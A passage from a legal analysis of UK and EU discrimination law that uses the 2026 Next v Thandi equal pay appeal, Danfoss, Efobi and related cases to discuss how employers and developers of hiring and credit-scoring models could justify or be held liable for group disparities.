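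The hard cases concern employers that are short of money. Craig Heskett, a probation officer, was entitled to move up three points on his pay scale each year until his employer slowed everyone's progress in response to a funding cut. This harmed younger staff, who had further to climb. As Martin explains in *Balancing the books*, the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that an employer's need to live within its means is more than a wish to save money and can be a legitimate aim. Lord Justice Underhill discouraged tribunals from labelling cases "costs alone" or "costs plus". They should decide on the fairest description of the employer's aim, and reject it only if it was solely to avoid higher costs. He conceded that it may be difficult to distinguish an employer that wants to cut costs from one that is in effect compelled to.

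### The 2024 ruling against Next

The retailer Next's case was close to that line. An Employment Tribunal in Leeds (2024) heard its defence to claims by 3,540 shop workers (sales consultants). The tribunal had already found their work equal in value to that of Next's warehouse operatives. Women made up 77.5% of the shop staff, and men 52.8% of the warehouse staff. The difference in basic pay was £0.92 an hour, according to Scottish Legal News' *Employment Appeal Tribunal allows Next’s appeal against equal pay claims*.

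Next set pay in its shops and warehouses by checking what its competitors paid. The tribunal accepted that market rates, the need to recruit and keep warehouse staff, and the general viability of the business explained the difference in pay. The human resources director, Lionel Mason, and his colleagues convinced the tribunal that "It was all about cost", and it accepted that the sex of the shop staff had not influenced anyone, even unconsciously.

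Next denied that its pay rates disadvantaged women, pointing out that its warehouse staff were almost evenly split between men and women and had been 53% women in 2002. But it had copied its rates from the wider warehouse market, and official statistics for 2012 to 2021 showed that over 80% of workers in basic storage jobs were men. The tribunal relied on this, on the much larger imbalance among shop staff, and on evidence that women had chosen shop work partly because the hours suited childcare. An employer that copies a market benchmark can therefore disadvantage one group even if its own workforce is fairly balanced.

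The company also pointed to the attractions of shop work, such as a 75% clothing allowance and an online system for swapping shifts. Almost no sales consultants had accepted an offer to move to the warehouses. The tribunal gave some weight to the allowance but very little to the offer, because a woman should not have to leave her job for another of equal value to earn the higher rate.

The tribunal agreed that Next could not have paid warehouse staff less without putting deliveries at risk. It then asked why Next had not paid the shop staff more, and found that the company could have afforded to but wanted to keep labour costs as low as possible. It described this aim as cost alone, and added that even if the aim had been legitimate, the business need did not outweigh the harm. If market forces were a "trump card", employers could lawfully keep pay low in an undervalued sector forever.

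Next successfully defended several bonuses because it could connect them to a particular staff shortage. In autumn 2021 Amazon was offering new warehouse recruits a £1,500 joining bonus, so Next paid its operatives an extra £1 an hour until 1 January 2022. It had also paid 10% more to those who returned early from furlough in 2020, after too few had volunteered. The shops had no such shortage either time.

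### The appeal

Mr Justice Bourne overturned the employment tribunal's ruling on basic pay in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *1) Next Retail Ltd 2) Next Distribution Ltd v Miss M Thandi* (2026), handed down on 7 September 2026. He upheld the finding that women were at a particular disadvantage, so Next still had to justify the difference in pay. But he held that the employment tribunal had focused on the wrong question. According to the judgment's summary, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *1) Next Retail Ltd 2) Next Distribution Ltd v Thandi and others* (2026), it should have concentrated on why warehouse staff earned more, instead of on why shop staff earned less and whether Next could afford to raise their pay.

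Viewed that way, Next's aim of recruiting and retaining enough people to run the warehouses was plainly legitimate. Next did not have to justify leaving shop pay where it was, because the shops had no trouble recruiting and retaining staff. Bourne also thought it unfair to call the argument a "trump card". He said that paying warehouse workers more simply because they tend to be paid more could embed discrimination, but that Next had paid them more because it needed the staff.

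The claimants had cross-appealed, arguing that Next had discriminated directly by relying on market rates without proving that the market itself was free of bias. Bourne rejected this argument. An employer must prove its own reasons for a pay difference, but its defence does not automatically fail because it cannot prove that other employers set pay without bias.

The tribunal had rejected Next's defence on seven pay terms. The table shows what happened to each on appeal.

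| Pay term | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | Justified | Next needed to pay the higher rate to staff its warehouses |
| One-off awards | Justified | Next had agreed them in bargaining with the warehouse workers' union |
| Long service awards | Justified | Similar reasoning |
| Sunday premium | Undecided | The tribunal had not explained its decision adequately |
| Night premium | Not justified | Next had ended the shops' premium at 5am instead of 6am to save money |
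| Overtime premium | Not justified | Next had withdrawn it from shop staff, and recruitment did not explain the difference |
| Paid rest breaks | Not justified | Next had stopped paying shop staff for breaks to fund a rise in the minimum wage |

Lewis Silkin's *Next successfully appeals equal pay ruling* (2026) lists the Sunday premium among the terms that Next justified, but Solicitors Journal's *Next Retail v Thandi* describes the tribunal's reasoning on it as inadequate. Leigh Day, the law firm that represents the claimants, reports in its statement *Appeal Tribunal leaves core equal pay findings intact as Next store workers* (2026) that the question should return to the tribunal.

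On each of the three terms on which Next lost, it had withdrawn or reduced a benefit for shop staff, so the reason for the difference lay in the shops and was cost. For basic pay, the reason lay in the warehouses. The distinction makes sense as an account of causes, but it also means that an employer is safer never offering the lower-paid group a benefit than offering one and later withdrawing it.

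### Whether the market excuses what it caused

Elizabeth George, a barrister and partner at Leigh Day who represents the claimants, objects to the ruling on basic pay. Next pays the market rate in both its shops and its warehouses, and that rate is higher in the market where most workers are men. If paying the market rate is enough to justify the difference, she argues, the conditions that produced the discrimination "then become the legal justification".

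Bourne's distinction between needing to pay a rate and merely following it does not fully answer her objection. If warehouse work pays more partly because employers have long valued men's work more highly, every firm that wants warehouse staff now has to pay that rate and can prove a genuine need. The pay difference then continues even though no single employer is at fault.

The best reply is that equal pay law holds employers responsible for their own pay decisions and cannot require each of them to correct the whole labour market. Next said in a stock exchange announcement that losing would have threatened many of its shops. It added that losing would have favoured retailers that contract out their warehouses, since their shop staff would have no warehouse colleagues to compare themselves with. Even so, under *Enderby* a shortage of candidates justifies only the share of a pay difference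 that it explains, if a court can work out that share. Next's need to attract warehouse staff does not show how much of the £0.92 difference reflected a real shortage and how much reflected the low value placed on shop work.

According to the National Archives, Tesco asked in November 2024 to call economists to testify about the two labour markets and what would have happened if it had paid shop staff more. The ruling may also help Marston, because it raised its directors' pay in response to a rival's offer.

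The *Next* litigation is probably not over. The claimants, who now number more than 6,000, intend to appeal, and Next has said it will seek permission to appeal on the contract terms on which it lost. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a Court of Appeal decision on permission. Slaughter and May's *Equal pay update* reports that, after the 2024 ruling, the claimants' solicitors suggested compensation could reach £30 million. The figure would presumably be much lower if basic pay were excluded.

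### Accuracy as a developer's market rate

A developer whose model selects fewer women will usually say that the model predicts well and that a fairer one would predict worse. It is then offering accuracy as a justification, as Next offered the market rate. Both factors look neutral but may reflect other people's past unfairness. On Bourne's reasoning, failing to prove that its training data is unbiased would not automatically make the developer liable for direct discrimination, but the developer or the deployer would still have to justify the group disadvantage.

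Whether accuracy can justify a disparity depends on what the model predicts. A lender needs to know who will repay, whatever its competitors do, so accurate predictions of repayment serve a real need. If a hiring model predicts recruiters' approval, greater accuracy only means that it copies their past decisions more closely, which cannot justify the disparity. The company would be preferring men because recruiters have tended to prefer them, much like an employer that pays warehouse workers more because warehouse workers tend to be paid more.

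The company should also have to be specific about its aim. The tribunal in *Next* warned that "business viability" was a generic category that needed careful scrutiny, and "accuracy" is at least as vague. If 5% of borrowers default, a program that predicts everyone will repay is right 95% of the time but useless to a lender.

Suppose the company in the running example wants to interview people who can do the job. A panel marks all 2,000 applications without seeing names and finds 500 men and 500 women well qualified. If the company drew lots for its 500 interviews, about 250 would go to well-qualified people. Its model gives 350 interviews to well-qualified people. The company then builds another version that leaves out career breaks and details that indicate them, such as employment dates. This version gives 346 interviews to well-qualified people.

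The whole model therefore yields 100 more well-qualified interviewees than a lottery would, but the information about career breaks contributes only four of them. The company would naturally quote the 100. But if a rejected woman challenges only the use of career breaks, the relevant figure is four, because that is all the company would lose by dropping the factor that disadvantages her.

Accuracy is usually a separate aim from saving money, even though a less accurate model also costs money through bad loans or poor recruits. Avoiding bad loans is part of running a sound lending business, and a tribunal that looked at the aim as a whole would probably accept it. But if the company has a fairer model that works equally well and just does not want to pay to install it, its remaining reason is cost, as it was when Next stopped paying shop staff for their breaks.

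Bourne's focus on the better-treated group is also hard to apply to hiring. Next could have raised shop pay without lowering warehouse pay, so the reasons for the two rates could be separated. The hiring company has only 500 interviews, so every reason for preferring one applicant is a reason for rejecting another, and it cannot justify its treatment of the men without also justifying its treatment of the women.

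### Models of nearly equal accuracy

According to the tribunal's findings, Next had no cheaper way to staff its warehouses, and raising shop pay would not have helped it staff them. A company using a model often has other ways to achieve the same aim. A different model or procedure that does so with a smaller disparity is called a less discriminatory alternative.

Such alternatives exist because features overlap. A model can estimate experience from years in a trade, the seniority of a person's last job or a description of past projects. Two models that rely on different combinations may make the same number of mistakes but about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. If one mostly underrates women and the other spreads its mistakes evenly, they can be equally accurate but select women at very different rates.

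A search for the fairest of these models can be written as:

minimise D(f), subject to L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + δ

Here f₀ is the current model and f is a possible replacement. L is the model's error in predicting the outcome that matters, D is the disparity between groups at the threshold the company actually uses, and δ is the extra error the company is willing to accept.

The developer fixes the target and δ, then trains many candidate models. It might drop or add features, give certain past cases more weight, change the model's settings, or penalise disparity during training. It measures L and D for each candidate, discards those with too much error and keeps the one with the smallest disparity. The data must include people's sex so that the developer can calculate D, but the chosen model does not need it as an input.

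A company that sets δ at zero can reject every alternative that is even slightly less accurate. That would be hard to reconcile with *Homer*. The case requires a tribunal to weigh the importance of the aim against the harm to the group, so a tiny gain in accuracy should not justify a large disparity.

The developer must also test the chosen model on people whose records it did not use in the search. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance moves the measured gap in selection rates by about 1.9 percentage points, the standard error in the earlier example. If 100 models all had a true gap of ten points and their random errors were independent, the best of them would typically appear to have a gap of only about five. In practice the errors are correlated because the models score the same people, so the gap is understated by less. But a company that reports only the figure from its search will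 still tend to exaggerate its success.

Searches of this kind have found better models in practice. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in January 2025 that its examiners had used freely available software to build alternatives to some lenders' credit scoring models. The alternatives seemed to have smaller disparities and to predict about as well. Similarly, the changes that Karvonen and Marks made inside their hiring models closed most of the gap between equally qualified candidates, which did not require passing over a better candidate.

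Changing what a model predicts can matter more than adjusting its features. Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied the American model for selecting patients for extra care, also trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted medical costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions. A developer who kept cost as the target and changed only the features would have missed most of that improvement.

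### The alternative in the running example

The version without career breaks would be a good candidate. Suppose that its results on new data are as follows.

| | Present model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 300 (30%) | 275 (27.5%) |
| Women interviewed | 200 (20%) | 225 (22.5%) |
| Difference in selection rates | 10 points | 5 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Well-qualified people interviewed | 350 of 500 | 346 of 500 |

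The alternative model halves the disparity, and 25 more women get interviews. The company also might not lose the four well-qualified people. Suppose 420 applicants appear on both lists, so the models differ on only 80 places. The present model fills 52 of those places with well-qualified people and the alternative fills 48. This difference of four is smaller than the standard error of about six, so the present model may not be better.

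The company would struggle to show that the present model is reasonably necessary on those figures. Its defence would be much stronger if the alternative had found only 300 well-qualified people, because switching would then lose half of the present model's advantage over a lottery. Even if the company adopted the alternative, it would still have to account for the remaining five points.

Some men would lose interviews under the alternative, and they might complain that the company had chosen it to help women. The new model would apply the same rules to everyone, and men with career breaks would benefit too, as single fathers would have under the revised Underground rosters. That is legally much safer than adding points to women's scores. But no reported UK judgment has decided whether an employer may choose between two neutral models partly because one selects more women, so some risk remains.

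### Who has to find the alternative

American law separates the question of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists from the rest of the justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act 1964 forbids employers to use practices with a disparate impact, the US term for indirect discrimination, unless they can justify them. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing this rule, but individuals can still sue under it. Claims proceed in three steps.

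| Point to prove | UK law | Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| A practice or factor disadvantages a group | Claimant | Claimant |
| The employer has a good enough reason for it | Employer, as part of proportionality | Employer, which must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
| A less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs | Employer must show that its own measure was reasonably necessary despite the alternatives | Claimant, who must also show that the employer refuses to adopt it |

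At the first step, an American claimant normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. If she can show that the parts of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis, she may challenge the process as a whole. This could help someone challenging decisions made by a complex model.

The third step matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it is in the running example. If nobody can tell whether the alternative is less accurate, an American claimant may lose because she has not proved that it would serve the employer's needs. In the UK, the same uncertainty should count against the company, because it has to prove that the present model is reasonably necessary.

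The difference is smaller in practice than it looks in the table, because tribunals rarely come up with alternatives themselves. In *Next*, the tribunal noted that a party who relies on a particular point has to raise it, even if the other side bears the burden of proof. When it upheld the attendance bonus that Next paid warehouse staff to stop them leaving for Amazon, it said that nobody had suggested an obvious alternative. In *Perkins*, the tribunal did identify one, recruiting managers from a wider pool, but was overturned on that point on appeal because it had not considered whether this would have worked.

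A claimant in the UK would therefore be wise to propose a specific alternative. She could do that without knowing how the model works, by asking what happens if the company leaves out career breaks, predicts job performance instead of recruiters' approval, or changes the threshold. The company would then have to test her suggestions or explain why they would fail. This division of work is reasonable because usually only the company or its supplier can run the tests.

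## Opaque systems and missing evidence

A claimant has to know that the current model disadvantages women before she can suggest a fairer one, but the company usually holds the figures that would show this. The European Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in the 1980s, when a Danish union challenged pay supplements that none of its members could understand.

### The Danfoss pay system

The manufacturer Danfoss paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade, then added individual supplements, mainly for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew their total pay but not which criteria Danfoss had applied to them or how much each had added, so a woman who earned less than a man in her grade could not find out why.

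The union first took up the cases of two women, one in a laboratory and one in a warehouse, and showed that men in each of their grades earned more on average. In April 1985 an industrial arbitration board rejected the claim because the figures covered too few people. The union tried again with figures on the pay of 157 workers between 1982 and 1986, in which the men earned 6.85% more on average than the women. This time the board asked the European Court of Justice what each side had to prove.

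The Court addressed opaque pay systems in *Handels- og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1989), usually called *Danfoss*. Where a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" (English text quoted in Sand, *Proving discrimination*, 2021), the employer must prove that its pay practice is not discriminatory once a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees.

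The Court reasoned that women in such a system can compare only averages, so requiring more would leave them with no effective way to enforce equal pay. It also expected the rule to lead employers to make their systems transparent, because an employer can prove its case only by showing how it applied its criteria.

The court did not specify how many employees are enough or how large the gap must be. Whether chance could have produced a 6.85% gap among 157 people depends on how much their pay varied. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, the gap would be about 4.3 standard errors if the standard deviation were 10% of average pay, and just over two if it were 20%.

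The Court also considered how Danfoss could defend each criterion if it turned out to work systematically against women.

| Criterion | What the employer must show |
|---|---|
| Flexibility, in the sense of adapting to different hours and places of work | That it matters for the employee's specific tasks |
| Flexibility, in the sense of the quality of the work | Nothing will do, because the employer cannot justify the result |
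| Training | That it matters for the employee's specific tasks |
| Seniority | No special justification needed |

The second row needs explanation. The employers' side had told the Court that "flexibility" covered enthusiasm, initiative and the amount of work done. The Court accepted that quality is a neutral criterion, but thought it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse, so it inferred that the employer must have misapplied the criterion if women systematically scored lower. That inference is strong for people already doing the same work in one grade, but weaker for job applicants, since the men and women who apply for a particular post may differ in their qualifications.

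The rule on seniority has since become a little stricter. In *Cadman*, the European Court of Justice (2006) kept it for ordinary cases but required employers to justify relying on seniority if a worker raises serious doubts that longer service improves performance in the job. Even then, an employer that bases pay on job evaluation does not have to prove what each worker learned.

The law firm Thompsons points out in *Brunnhofer v Bank der Osterreichischen Postparkasse AG* that transparency is a recurring theme in the Court's equal pay cases. An Austrian bank paid Ms Brunnhofer a smaller monthly supplement than a man in the same job classification and said he was more able. The Court held in 2001 that an employer cannot justify a difference it fixed at recruitment by pointing to performance it could assess only later. A similar rule for automated decisions would prevent a company from defending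 a rejection with information its model was never given.

### What a claimant still has to prove

A claimant can rely on *Danfoss* only if she has the averages. Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer, did not have them. She applied twice to a German company advertising for an experienced software developer, and it rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She asked for the file of whoever got the job, to show that she was better qualified.

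In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the European Court of Justice held that EU law does not entitle a rejected applicant to know whether the employer hired someone else. But a court may treat an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts that point to discrimination. The German court could also consider that the company had not interviewed Meister even though it did not dispute her expertise.

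British law is no easier for applicants. Mr Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman with qualifications in computing, made more than 30 unsuccessful applications for management and IT jobs at Royal Mail between 2011 and 2015. At the hearing, Royal Mail called two managers who could describe its recruitment process in general, but nobody who had rejected his applications.

In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), Efobi argued before the Supreme Court that section 136 of the Equality Act had removed the claimant's initial burden of proof, because it uses the words "if there are facts", while the older statutes had required the complainant to prove them. He also argued that the tribunal should have drawn an inference against Royal Mail because the recruiters did not give evidence.

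Lord Leggatt rejected both arguments. The claimant must still prove, on the balance of probabilities, facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. At this first stage the tribunal must ignore any explanation the employer gives, so the claimant does not have to disprove it. Because explanations are irrelevant at this stage, the tribunal also cannot hold the lack of one against the employer. It may sometimes draw other conclusions from a witness's absence, but this is a matter of common sense and depends on whether the witness was available and what they could have said.

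Efobi wanted the tribunal to infer that the successful candidates were of a different race and that the recruiters knew his race. Lord Leggatt saw no reason for it to do so. The claim would have failed even if both facts had been established, because a difference in race and a difference in treatment show only that discrimination is possible. If Efobi had passed the first stage, Royal Mail might have been in real difficulty without the recruiters' evidence.

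The case note *Efobi v Royal Mail Group* criticises the Supreme Court for avoiding the question of how the burden of proof should work in discrimination cases, and suggests that addressing it might have changed the outcome. The criticism has some force, because Lord Leggatt explained that the burden moves to employers since they hold the information about their own reasons, but they also hold much of the information that claimants need at the first stage.

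Separating explanations from facts makes *Meister* and *Efobi* easier to reconcile. A company that will not say why its model rejected a woman is withholding an explanation, which a tribunal must disregard at the first stage. If it will not say what proportions of men and women the model selected, it is withholding facts she needs to get past that stage. *Meister* allows a court to count that refusal against the company, and nothing in *Efobi* clearly forbids it. Lord Leggatt quoted the Advocate General's opinion in *Meister* but did not discuss the Court's ruling on refusals.

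### Whether an unexplained model is a Danfoss pay system

*Danfoss* is relevant to recruitment as well as pay. The Court relied on a 1988 judgment against France, where it had condemned an opaque recruitment system because national courts could not check whether it gave men and women equal access to jobs. A rejected applicant can make the same complaint about a hiring model that nobody outside the company can inspect.

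One obstacle to applying the rule directly is the difference in who is being compared. The Danish women were in the same grades as the men, so the average pay figures compared people doing equal work. But the 30% and 20% selection rates in the running example cover everyone who applied. To match *Danfoss*, the claimant would need to show a gap between similarly qualified men and women.

The other obstacle is that the engineers behind a large model may be unable to explain its scores, whereas Danfoss's managers could presumably have explained the supplements. But this is as weak an excuse here as under *Essop*, because the Court was concerned with what the women could prove. The company using the model also chose it.

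A complex model that people can query by rerunning it on altered applications is a better test of the analogy. If each application has 20 yes-or-no entries, changing them one at a time for 2,000 applicants takes 40,000 runs, which is manageable. Testing every combination would take 1,048,576 runs per applicant, so some interactions between entries would go unexamined. Even so, "totally lacking in transparency" would be a poor description of such a model, although nobody could explain its behaviour by reading its weights.

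What matters for the claimant is who can run the queries.

| What the claimant can obtain | Is she in the same position as the Danfoss women? |
|---|---|
| Selection rates only | Yes, even if the company's own engineers can query the model |
| Selection rates and the company's summary of its own tests | Partly, because she can read the reasons but cannot check them |
| Access for an independent expert, with the applicants' files and the original version | No, because the expert can identify which features produced the gap |
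| Selection rates, after the supplier has deleted the version that made the decisions | Yes, and the company can no longer put it right |

On this view, a short points formula that a company keeps secret is closer to the Danfoss system than a large neural network that an expert may test is. An expert's time is expensive, and *Danfoss* put the work of explaining on the employer. A sensible rule would therefore keep the burden on the company until it has either explained the gap itself or paid for independent access.

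The rule would make the most difference in direct discrimination claims. In an indirect discrimination claim, unexplained selection rates are already enough under *Essop*. A direct discrimination claim needs facts that suggest sex was the reason for the decision, which are much harder to find from outside.

### What people can find out

Until April 2014, the Equality Act let someone who suspected discrimination send the employer a standard questionnaire, and a tribunal could draw an inference if the employer failed to reply within eight weeks or gave evasive answers. Parliament abolished this procedure. People can still write to an employer with questions, but the Act no longer specifically provides for an inference if the employer doesn't answer. A tribunal can order an employer to disclose documents once a claim is under way, much as an American court has ordered the software company Workday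 to hand over evidence. The claimant still has to start the claim without those documents.

Data protection law offers another route. The UK's version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) originally allowed an organisation to make a significant decision about someone by purely automated means only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced those rules from February 2026. It generally allows such decisions but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health.

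In return, the organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Rejecting a job application or refusing a loan would normally count as significant. People can still request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

These safeguards apply only where there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. They probably would not apply if a recruiter reads every application and often departs from the model's ranking, but probably would if the recruiter approves the list without reading it. The Equality Act applies either way, so a company that avoids the duty to inform can still be liable for discrimination.

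The European Court of Justice has explained what "meaningful information" means under the EU's version of the GDPR. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and an Austrian court found that the company had not told him enough.

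According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from the data protection site datenschutz notizen, adds that general principles are also insufficient, because the explanation must concern the individual case.

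That would show the woman in the earlier example, who scored 40 against a threshold of 50, that either an unbroken work history or the missing certificate would have got her an interview. If the company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

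The ruling does not bind British courts, because the Court gave it after the UK had left the EU, but they may take it into account. The main weakness of the right for a discrimination claim is that it covers only one person's data. The customer can learn why his score was low but not whether women or older people tend to score lower. So the right helps to establish the reasons for a decision but seldom the initial facts that *Efobi* requires. The exception is an explanation that shows that a protected characteristic affected the decision. If a lender told a man that it would have approved him had he been a woman, as was true of the Finnish credit applicant, he would have strong evidence of direct discrimination.

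### The EU Pay Transparency Directive

The EU has gone further on pay. Its 2023 Pay Transparency Directive gives employees the right to ask how their employer sets their pay and what it pays men and women on average for equal work. It also bans employers from asking applicants about their previous salaries. An employer that fails to meet the directive's main transparency duties has to prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has no other evidence. This rule does not apply if the employer proves that its breach was clearly unintentional and minor.

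Under the directive, a court avoids the difficulty in *Danfoss* of deciding whether a system is "totally" opaque. It only has to decide whether the employer published or supplied what the law required.

The directive also requires an employer to carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if three conditions are met:

- its pay report shows a difference of at least 5% between men's and women's average pay in any category of workers doing equal work;
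- it has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria;
- it has not corrected the difference within six months of reporting it.

Videbaek Munkholm (2026) quotes the directive's broad definition of pay, which includes bonuses and benefits in kind as well as salary. Danfoss would have exceeded the limit, since its gap of 6.85% of women's pay equals about 6.4% of men's pay. HMRC's gaps of 1.9% and 2.3% in *McNeil* would have been well below it.

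An employer that skips a required assessment breaches a transparency duty, which shifts the burden of proof, but a 5% gap alone does not shift it. Employers with at least 150 workers do not have to submit their first reports until June 2027, so there is little experience of how the 5% rule works in practice.

Most governments missed the 7 June 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law. By 18 September only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so in full, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale*. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had done so in part, and 13 countries were working on drafts. The other six, including Germany and Denmark, had published nothing. The European Commission had not begun formal proceedings against any of them.

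Spain has since adopted a decree-law to implement the directive, and the decree-law took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*. Under the Spanish constitution, a decree-law lapses unless the lower house of parliament confirms it within 30 days. An employee of a private company generally cannot enforce a directive against her employer before her country has implemented it, so a worker at Danfoss itself might still have to rely on the 1989 judgment.

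The directive does not bind the UK or cover selection by software, but its method would suit automated decisions. A law could require deployers to record selection rates by group, keep the version of the model they used and answer reasonable questions about both. A deployer that did not do so would have to prove that it had not discriminated. At present, under *Efobi*, a company that keeps no such records may be safer than one that does.

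### Missing demographic data

A company cannot calculate selection rates for men and women, or for different ethnic groups, unless it knows which group each applicant belongs to. Many companies do not ask applicants for this information. Some think data protection law forbids it, although the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, subject to safeguards. Others worry that recruiters will see the answers, or that applicants will suspect recruiters can see them.

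An auditor without this data can try to estimate it. First names usually reveal a person's sex, though less reliably for names that both sexes use or that the reference list rarely includes. Ethnicity is harder. US regulators looking for discrimination in lending have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live:

P(e | s, a) = P(e | s) × P(a | e) ÷ Σ [P(e′ | s) × P(a | e′)]

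Here e is an ethnic group, s is the surname and a is the area. The sum covers every group e′. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Asian and 40% are white, and that 0.02% of the country's Asian population and 0.005% of its white population live in the person's area. The probability that this person is Asian is

(0.60 × 0.02) ÷ (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.005) = 0.012 ÷ 0.014 ≈ 86%

The formula assumes that, within each ethnic group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It also needs surnames that differ between groups. Many Black Caribbean people in Britain have the same surnames as white British people, so the method would often rely almost entirely on the area.

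Errors in the estimates can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 white applicants and 700 of 1,000 applicants from ethnic minorities, and an auditor misclassifies 100 people from each group.

| | Approval rate of those labelled white | Approval rate of those labelled minority | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
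| Errors unrelated to approval | 79% | 71% | 8 points |
| Errors related to the area | 83% | 67% | 16 points |

Random errors mix the two groups and shrink the apparent gap. In the last row, the auditor misclassifies 100 minority applicants in wealthy, mostly white areas as white, and the lender approves 90 of them. The auditor also misclassifies 100 white applicants in poorer, more diverse areas as members of minorities, and the lender approves 60 of them. The apparent gap grows by six points although the lender's decisions are the same.

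Auditors can avoid labelling people by counting each one fractionally, so that the person in the earlier calculation counts as 86% Asian and 14% white. This can hide discrimination between people with similar names and addresses. Suppose 50 white and 50 Asian applicants each have an estimated 50% chance of being white and 50% chance of being Asian, and the lender approves 45 of the white applicants and 35 of the Asian ones. The auditor credits each group with half of the 80 approvals and reports an approval rate of 80% for both, although the real rates are 90% for white applicants and 70% for Asian applicants.

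Estimated data is good enough to decide where to look more closely, but a court should be wary of treating it as proof either way. The auditor should at least ask a random sample of applicants for their real details, to measure how often the estimates are wrong and whether the errors are related to the outcome.

A fairly small sample may be enough on its own. With accurate answers from 200 men and 200 women, the standard error in the running example would be about 4.3 percentage points, so a ten-point gap would be 2.3 standard errors from zero. But people can decline to answer, and those who decline may have had different results from those who reply. More people might take part if an independent body collected the answers and kept them from recruiters.

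Any rule that shifts the burden of proof to companies with missing records should allow for applicants who choose not to disclose their ethnicity. It would be fair to hold a company responsible for failing to ask or for discarding the answers, but not to presume discrimination because applicants declined to answer.

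## Whether the developer or the deployer must answer

Section 69 rests on the assumption that employers can explain their own pay decisions. An employer that buys a screening tool can explain only part of a decision, and the tool's developer can explain only another part.

| Point in dispute | What the developer usually has | What the deployer usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one group did worse | Scores from many customers | Records of its own applicants and whom it interviewed |
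| What caused the difference | The features, the training data and each version of the model | The threshold, the settings and what recruiters did with the scores |
| Whether the cause is tainted | The target and the source of the data | Knowledge of how its own managers judge people |
| Whether the aim is legitimate | Very little | The needs of the job |
| Whether an alternative would work | The means to build and test one | Evidence of who can do the job |

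Suppose the company in the running example bought its model, and that the 300 men and 200 women it interviews are all the applicants who score 70 or more. Another 150 men and 200 women score at least 60 but less than 70. If the company had instead picked 500 people at random from everyone who scored 60 or more, it would have interviewed about 265 men and 235 women, and the gap in selection rates would have been three points instead of ten. The developer may be able to explain why more men than women score 70 or more, but only the company can explain why it needed people with scores that high.

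### How far UK law reaches a developer

An employer cannot defeat an indirect discrimination claim by pointing out that it bought the software. The Equality Act covers the arrangements an employer makes for deciding whom to hire, including the use of a supplier's model. The developer is harder to hold liable because it is not offering the job. Recruitment agencies have duties under section 55, but a company that only scores people who have already applied may not provide the kind of service that section covers.

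Sections 109 to 112 extend liability to people connected with someone else's discrimination.

| Section | Who is liable | Limit for claims against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 109 | An employer for its employees' acts, and a principal for acts its agent does with its authority | It makes the customer liable for the supplier, not the supplier for the customer |
| 110 | The employee or agent who did the act | The developer must be an agent, and the act must put its customer in breach |
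| 111 | Anyone who instructs, causes or induces another to discriminate | The two must have a relationship in which the first could unlawfully discriminate against the second |
| 112 | Anyone who knowingly helps another to discriminate | A developer that believes its model is fair does not knowingly help |

The agency route looks the most promising, but British courts have read "agent" fairly narrowly. In *Ministry of Defence v Kemeh* (2014), a contractor's employee racially abused an army cook. The Court of Appeal held that doing work that benefited the Ministry did not make the employee its agent. A developer whose system sends rejections in the employer's name is closer to being an agent, since it deals with applicants on the employer's behalf, but a developer that only supplies a ranking may not qualify.

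An awkward side effect of section 112 is that a developer that tests its model, finds a disparity and keeps selling the model is more exposed to liability than one that never tests.

The law on direct discrimination may also have a gap. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that when a manager innocently acts on a colleague's biased report, the colleague, not the manager, discriminates directly. The employer is liable for the colleague under section 109. If the biased report comes from a supplier that is neither an employee nor an agent, perhaps nobody is liable for direct discrimination. A claimant could reply that the employer adopted the model's rule as its own, as the council in *James* adopted the state pension age. That argument works only if the rule matches a protected characteristic closely enough.

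### Mobley v. Workday

An American court has let applicants sue a developer as the employers' agent. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring, according to surveys, but that there has been little litigation, possibly because many applicants do not know when an employer has used it.

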